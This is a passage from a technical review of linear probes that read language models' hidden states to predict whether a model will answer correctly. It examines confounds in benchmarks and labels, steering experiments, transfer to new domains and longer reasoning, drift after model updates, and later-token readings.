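The fairest way to test whether a model's hidden state contains information specific to that model is to swap it for the hidden state of a similar model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For example, they trained a linear probe on Llama's hidden states to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly.

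On the full mathematics test sets, a model's own hidden state predicted its success no better than the best alternative. On factual questions, the hidden state had an advantage for only one of the three models. That model's hidden states also predicted the other models' success well, so they may simply represent questions better.

Any two of the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A hidden state that predicts Llama's success therefore mostly predicts Qwen's too, so a comparison on all questions could miss information specific to Qwen. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, the model's own hidden state predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by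 about 5%. It still had no advantage in mathematics.

This test somewhat favours the model's own state. Llama's hidden state may contain information about Llama's success, which would mislead a predictor of Qwen's success because the two models always have opposite results on these questions. But that information would also be model-specific, so the result is still evidence that hidden states contain such information for factual questions. The advantage grew through the middle and later layers, as we would expect if the model starts to recall the fact while it processes the question. A mathematics problem has no such fact to recall, and success depends more on working that the model has not yet written.

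If each answer scores 1 or 0, routing a prompt to a different model changes the score only when one model is right and the other is wrong. This happens on about 20% to 25% of the prompts. Every probe in the study did much worse on these prompts than on the full factual sets, so a good overall AUROC can greatly exaggerate how useful a probe will be for choosing between models.

### The model's own output probabilities

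When the answer is a single token, the model's output probabilities can be almost as informative as a probe. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3 models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion follows. The model had to answer YES or NO. Before it chooses, the model gives each word a score, and the difference between the two scores is

m = u·h

Here h is the top layer's hidden state at the position that produces the answer, and u is the difference between the output matrix's rows for YES and NO. This margin is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with weights the model already has. The table shows how well the margin and a fitted probe separate valid conclusions from invalid ones.

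| Model | Margin | Fitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The smallest model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, half of which had valid conclusions, so its accuracy was 50%. Its margin of YES over NO was always above zero but usually higher for valid conclusions, so the knowledge that seemed concealed in its hidden state was also detectable in its output. Moving the cut-off on this margin raised accuracy to 81% without a probe. For the two larger models, a fitted probe added only about 0.01 to the AUROC.

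These probes predict whether a conclusion is valid, not whether the model will answer correctly. The control is also weaker for longer answers, because their first token may reveal little. In the study by Lee and colleagues, uncertainty about the first token predicted the difficulty ratings much less well than the probes did, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.18 for two of the three models. A model's stated confidence isn't a good substitute either. It had an average AUROC of 0.57 on trivia in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

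### Prompts and labels that create a signal

A probe's accuracy can be misleading when researchers combine several datasets. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen3-14B's hidden state at the last prompt token identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After the researchers removed the linear effects of the source benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

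This fall was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from only one benchmark, so removing the source also removes the label. The probe would have failed even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment shows that this dataset can't separate the two explanations, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

The same problem affects predictions of success, because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Qwen3-14B correctly answered 73.2%, 93.6% and 91.2% of the questions in the three benchmarks. A predictor given only each question's benchmark would have an AUROC of 0.69 on the combined set, although it couldn't rank any two questions from the same benchmark. Researchers can check for this by reporting the AUROC for each benchmark separately.

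Labeling answers too loosely can also create a false signal. Villuri and colleagues, in an experiment on writing conclusions, first marked an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference answer, which gave a success rate of 15.7%. Two strong language models, which agreed with each other at least 99% of the time, graded the answers strictly and marked 5.5% correct. Keyword overlap depends partly on how long and complete an answer looks, so a hidden state that reflects the answer's form will appear to predict correctness. Testing on new kinds of problem didn't reveal the error because those labels had the same flaw.

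Those probes read the hidden state after the answer, but labels can cause the same problem for a probe at the end of the prompt. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, a probe that predicts length will seem to predict quality. It may also seem to predict the gain from longer reasoning, if the reasoning makes the final answers longer. Comparing the probe with a text-only baseline doesn't reveal this problem, because both are trained on the same labels.

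A probe trained on correct labels may still track something that usually goes with correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested whether that could be the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu sampled several answers to mathematics and film questions from four models, kept one right and one wrong answer per question, and asked the model that produced them whether each was correct. Lu then fitted a direction to the difference between right and wrong answers in one subject and used it to rank answers in the other, testing only on answers that the model had confidently misjudged.

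Wrong answers that the model had endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it had rejected, the opposite of what would happen if the direction tracked correctness. This held for all four models in both directions of transfer, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.87 for ranking the endorsed wrong answers higher. Lu chose these cases to distinguish the two explanations, so they don't show how often a probe would make this mistake in ordinary use.

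Lu read the hidden states at the end of the answer. A probe at the end of the prompt runs before there is an answer, but it could still track how confident the model will be. It would then give high scores to prompts that the model answers confidently and wrongly. If we used those scores to decide when to retrieve documents, we would skip some of the prompts where retrieval could help most.

### Whether the model uses the information

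Kazei found a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state that separates upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and pushed the state along it at the last prompt token.

On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, pushing the hidden state along this direction by nearly its own size made 97% of the answers begin like a refusal, usually with "As". Only 30% became full refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway. Forcing the model to begin with such words, without changing the hidden state, had about the same effect. A slightly larger push in the opposite direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers. Pushes in random directions, up to the size of the hidden state, had no such effect. The model therefore does use this direction, but mainly to choose its first word.

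*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* reports a similar effect for a direction that separates answerable from unanswerable questions. Adding this direction made models abstain on 97% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95% of answerable ones. The direction controls whether a model abstains but does not help it recognize which questions it should abstain on.

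Kazei also pushed the hidden state along the direction that predicts correct answers, but this had no comparable effect. Few answers changed, and most of those were to the same handful of borderline questions. Pushing in opposite directions changed the answers in similar ways. Kazei's explanation is that a model can always begin a refusal, but a correct answer requires a particular fact that a push can't supply. This appears to be the only published test of a success direction read at the end of the prompt.

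The failure is weak evidence about success directions in general. In this model, the success probe was barely better than the text-only baselines, so the direction may contain little information about the model's own knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B would be a better model to test because its probe beat those baselines by 25 points on PopQA.

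## Tests on new domains, longer reasoning, retrained models and later tokens

Researchers trained and tested most of the probes described so far on the same model and the same kind of prompt. In everyday use, however, people ask new kinds of questions, and developers change how long a model reasons or replace its weights. The model also computes a new hidden state with every token it writes, so a probe can use a later state instead of the one at the end of the prompt.

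### New kinds of question

The direction that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on trivia carries over to other factual questions and simple arithmetic, but not to GSM8K, where its AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60 across the six models. The lowest score belonged to Llama 3.3 70B, whose success on trivia was the easiest to predict. Training on more trivia questions didn't help, and even picking the best layer after seeing the GSM8K results gave only 0.55 to 0.68.

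The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the paper's suggestion that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may rely on separate internal signals. The three example problems in each prompt showed only the final number, so the models had to answer without writing out any working, and they solved only 11% to 44% of the problems. We don't know how well the trivia direction would do on a model that works through each problem first. The same direction worked well on simple arithmetic, so mathematics itself isn't the obstacle.

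A probe trained on other mathematics problems does much better on GSM8K. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH's competition problems and tested them on GSM8K, using models that could write out their working. The AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 for six of the seven combinations of model and reasoning level, and 0.52 for the seventh, the DeepSeek-distilled model. Probes trained on GSM8K itself had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.77.

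Transfer in the other direction was less reliable. Probes trained on GSM8K had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.80 on MATH for three Qwen models, but only 0.54 to 0.66 for gpt-oss and the distilled model. MATH is more varied, so a probe trained on it is less likely to rely on features specific to one kind of problem. Variety probably also explains why trivia was the best training set for Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. The directions they trained on narrower sets, such as Olympic medals, were mostly at right angles to one another.

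*How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (Jafar, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse probes on Gemma 3 4B do on question sets they weren't trained on, using nine sets of medical questions and five sets of questions about a given passage. Probes trained on one medical set had an average AUROC of 0.62 on that set and 0.56 on the other medical sets. For the passage questions, the figures were 0.76 and 0.71. Probes trained on one kind of question did no better than chance on the other.

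Training on several sets at once helped, especially when the researchers kept only the 250 most useful of the hidden state's 2,560 entries. On sets left out of training, this raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.69 for medical questions and from 0.76 to 0.81 for passage questions. Keeping far fewer entries may hurt performance on new domains. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), a correctness probe trained on trivia still worked on PopQA with 256 dimensions but not with 16 or fewer, and tests on questions like those in its training data didn't reveal the problem.

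A probe can also rank new questions well and still lead to bad decisions. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on questions about cities, but with the cut-off chosen on trivia, it classified only 50% of them correctly, the same as guessing. A direction and cut-off trained on city questions classified 77% correctly. The old cut-off fails when the scores on new questions all shift up or down, so that nearly all of them fall on one side of it. An allocator using that cut-off would treat nearly all the city questions alike.

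The remedy is to run the model on a few hundred prompts of the new kind, then either reset the cut-off or refit the slope and offset that turn scores into probabilities. Recalibration doesn't help when a direction's AUROC is near 0.5, as on GSM8K, because the recalibrated direction would give nearly every prompt the average success rate. The only fix then is to train on the new kind of question.

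### Longer reasoning

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that as gpt-oss-20b's reasoning level goes from low to high, a linear probe's average AUROC over three datasets falls from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy on MATH alone rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. They trained a new probe at each level, so the AUROC falls because the outcomes are harder to predict, not because of poor transfer between levels.

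| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, where accuracy rose to 92.0%, the AUROC didn't fall. AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average AUROC. Its AUROC at high reasoning depends on only two failed problems, and the paper gives it as 0.286 in one place and 0.375 in another.

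AMC, which isn't part of the average, is better evidence. At high reasoning the model still failed about 485 of the test problems, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.69 is too large to be chance. The fall has four plausible explanations.

The AMC probes may have had too few failures to learn from, since they had only 640 training problems. If the model failed these as often as the test problems, they included about 250 failures at low reasoning and 105 at high. MATH's 6,000 training problems would still include about 480 failures at high reasoning, which fits the stable AUROC on MATH. Training a MATH probe on a subset with only 100 failures would test this explanation. It can't fully explain the results for reasoning models, though, because the DeepSeek-distilled model and gpt-oss at medium reasoning both solved 91.4% of MATH, but their AUROCs were 0.74 and 0.84.

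Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled five answers per problem at every reasoning level, so the number of samples can't by itself explain a change between levels. But using only five can add more noise to the labels at high reasoning. Each label records whether the majority answer is right. If the model solves a problem 70% of the time, it will get at most two of five answers right in 16% of cases, and the problem will then usually count as a failure. If longer reasoning turns many problems the model almost never solves into ones it usually solves, more of the remaining failures will be due to chance.

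Lugoloobi and colleagues think part of the fall occurs because the signal is no longer linear. Their evidence is that a small nonlinear network had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But the network's higher average comes entirely from AIME, where it scored 0.858 and there were only two failures to predict. It did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610). Its Spearman correlation with success rates on AMC was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe.

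**The outcome may be decided during the reasoning.** A long solution gives the model more chances to find or miss the right approach after the probe has read the prompt. The word-count baseline supports this explanation, or one of the first two, because its AUROC on AMC also fell, from 0.69 to 0.63. Word counts don't depend on the hidden state, so a change in how the model represents the problem can't explain that fall. Lugoloobi and colleagues could investigate further by checking whether the five answers they already have for each failed problem disagree more at high reasoning.

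They also found that the length of the reasoning increasingly followed how difficult humans find the problem, and they give this as a reason for the probe's decline. But the probe uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes any reasoning, so the length of the reasoning can't make that state less informative.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that longer reasoning removes information from the prompt's hidden state. The decline in probe performance may also matter less for predicting gain. Where high reasoning almost always succeeds, the gain from it is close to the failure rate at low reasoning, which the better of the two probes predicts. The weaker, high-reasoning probe matters mainly for hard problems, where longer reasoning may also fail.

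### Retrained models

Further training can move the information a probe uses to a different direction in the hidden state, so the old probe misses part of it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model during reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered about half the loss, with accuracy falling only to 0.792.

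Each prompt in this experiment paired several names with one-word tasks, then added distracting text and a question about one name's task. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted the word paired with that name, not whether the answer would be right. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed probe can go out of date, but not how quickly a probe that predicts correctness would. The loss remaining after refitting is also uncertain, because a related test on the same kind of training found no clear trend in refitted probes.

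Studies of safety probes, which recognise things like harmful requests, suggest that how well a probe works after a model update depends on the type of update. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes left unchanged performed worse after the model was fine-tuned, and that retraining them on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Probes that read the answer lost at least as much performance as those that read the prompt. Quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, caused a smaller loss than fine-tuning. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports a smaller loss from quantization.

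In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), the old probes still ranked prompts well after the model was updated, and refitting them changed their AUROC by a median of less than 0.01. But the old threshold no longer produced the intended rate of false alarms, a problem that someone checking only the AUROC would miss. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting false alarms caught 94% of the damaged cases and cleared 89% of the undamaged ones.

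Success probes take more work to check after a model update than safety probes do, because their labels can change too. A harmful request is still harmful after an update, so refitting a safety probe requires only new hidden states. But an update can raise a prompt's success rate from 0.2 to 0.9, and if the hidden state stayed the same, the old probe would still predict 0.2. A success probe therefore needs to be refit after each model update, using new answers as well as new hidden states.

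A small calibration check shows whether we can keep using the old probe in the meantime. We can sample one answer to each of a few hundred current prompts, group the prompts into bins by predicted success rate, and compare the predicted and measured rates in each bin. With 100 prompts in a bin, the measured rate has a standard error of at most 0.05. If the bins are in the right order but the predicted rates are too high or too low, fitting a new slope and offset will correct most of the error. If the order is wrong too, the old probe isn't safe to use.

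A probe that predicts gain requires answers under both procedures, and the standard error of a bin's average gain can then reach 0.07. The check is worth repeating occasionally even when the model hasn't changed, because users' prompts change too.

### What one prompt state cannot predict

Suppose a model answers a prompt correctly half the time. It processes the prompt the same way each time, so the hidden state at the end is the same for every sampled answer. A probe that uses only this state therefore gives the correct and incorrect answers the same score, and more training data or extra layers can't change this.

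The best the probe can do is predict the expected score. If it predicts p, its average squared error on this prompt is

½(1 − p)² + ½p² = 0.25 + (p − 0.5)²

This is smallest at p = 0.5, where it is still 0.25. The remaining error comes from sampling, and only information from after the prompt can reduce it.

Sampling also limits the AUROC, so even a very good probe can score modestly on sampled answers. Say half the prompts have a success rate of 0.9, the other half have a rate of 0.5, and a probe predicts these rates exactly. If we draw one answer per prompt and measure how well the predictions rank right answers above wrong ones, the AUROC is only 0.74. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.5, the AUROC would be 0.5, even if the probe predicted every rate exactly.

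The limit disappears at temperature zero, because the prompt then determines the answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used this setting, so random sampling can't explain why their AUROCs on trivia reached only about 0.8. A perfect prediction was possible in principle, but making it could require as much computation as writing the answer.

Expected gain is not subject to this limit, because it is already an average over the answers the model might give. With a success rate of 0.5 and a perfect verifier, a second sample adds 0.25 on average, which a perfect probe could predict. We can do better after seeing the first answer, because the second sample adds 0.5 if that answer was wrong and nothing if it was right. Stopping after a right first answer, as in the earlier example of drawing samples one at a time, therefore solves as many prompts as always drawing two samples, but uses a quarter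 fewer samples on average.

### Reading after the answer has started

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested whether the first few tokens of an answer can separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to decide from given facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then, and trained a linear probe on these averages to predict whether the final answer would be right.

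Each of 73 pairs had a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%). A probe on the end of the prompt would score both answers the same, which counts as 50%.

The advantage doesn't seem to depend on the hidden state. A word-count classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. The probe's accuracy also came mostly from detecting answers that would state a conclusion too soon. In a larger set of pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer stated its conclusion first, but only 52% otherwise. On GSM8K it was right 53% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

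Waiting for the first 48 tokens also improved predictions across different puzzles. A predictor using puzzle features and the probabilities of those tokens had an AUROC of 0.68. Adding the hidden state at the end of the prompt raised it to 0.71, and adding the states from the first 48 tokens raised it to 0.76. When Kirin tested the end-of-prompt state against the puzzle features alone, the gain was small enough to be chance.

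Kirin also used hidden states from the prompt to predict how many loops each puzzle needed and allocate them accordingly. The model solved 38% of the puzzles with one loop and 84% with two, counting a puzzle as solved if either of two answers was right. But the probe's choices did not clearly beat assigning the same mix of loop counts at random at any of the 19 budgets tested. With only 50 test puzzles, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

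Predictions made at the end of the answer can be much more accurate than those made at the end of the prompt. *HARISSA* describes a system with one predictor of success at each position. The system uses an adapter, so neither predictor is a plain probe on an unchanged model. The table shows AUROCs for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on MedQA (medical exam questions) and BBH (general reasoning tasks).

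| Predictor | MedQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only the question's text | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| State at the end of the prompt | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| State at the end of the answer | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The difference is larger on MedQA. *HARISSA* suggests that the difficulty of BBH questions is visible in the text, while success on medical questions depends on whether the model knows a particular fact. The adapter helped the later reading more, raising its AUROC by 0.12 on MedQA, while the prompt reading gained at most 0.04 on any task.

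Whether it is worth trying a direct answer before deciding to use reasoning depends on how long the attempt takes. On MedQA, a direct answer took 9.8 seconds and an answer with reasoning took 81 seconds. When the researchers tuned the system on separate data, the best setting wrote a direct answer to every question and moved on to reasoning only if that answer looked wrong, without using the prompt prediction. This gave 85.7% accuracy at an average of 33.0 seconds, compared with 85.2% at 55.1 seconds when choosing from the prompt alone.

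The system reasoned on 29% of the questions, so discarded direct answers added only about 2.8 seconds per question on average (0.29 × 9.8). The prompt-only version avoided this delay, but its average time implies that it reasoned on roughly 64% of questions.

The prompt prediction was more useful for choosing between four sizes of Qwen model. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, took 5.8 seconds per MedQA question and got about half of them right. The system used the prompt prediction to skip this model on most questions. Without the option to skip it, accuracy was 6.3 points lower at a similar average time. The prompt prediction is therefore most useful when the first attempt is likely to fail and is slow compared with the next one.

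Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, found that a better predictor can make up for using the hidden state at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the answer. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, usually before the prompt, and trains them together with a linear probe. The vectors change the model's hidden states, so the method needs its own pass over the prompt, as an adapter does. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, this method at the end of the prompt beat an ordinary linear probe at the end of the answer.

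The comparison changes both the method and when the reading is taken, so it doesn't show that the prompt contains as much information as the answer. The method also requires much more training, up to about 27 hours on one GPU. It still did poorly on new domains. When it was trained on two of trivia, medical questions and GSM8K, its AUROC on the third was only 0.52 to 0.63.

Reading the hidden state at two token positions may need a separate probe for each. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* tested a probe at a new token position without retraining it. The probe worked for a Gemma model, but the result was near chance for a Llama model and not statistically significant for a Qwen model.

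Once several answers are finished, hidden states from early in the answer may add nothing. Kirin gave a predictor the length and token probabilities of each finished answer, features of the question, and the number of other answers that agreed. Adding the probe on the first 48 tokens made no measurable difference to how well the predictor decided which answers to trust. A system that can wait for several answers should therefore check their agreement before relying on an earlier probe. But if it has to start all its samples at once to respond quickly, it must choose how many from the prompt, because the later signals aren't available yet.
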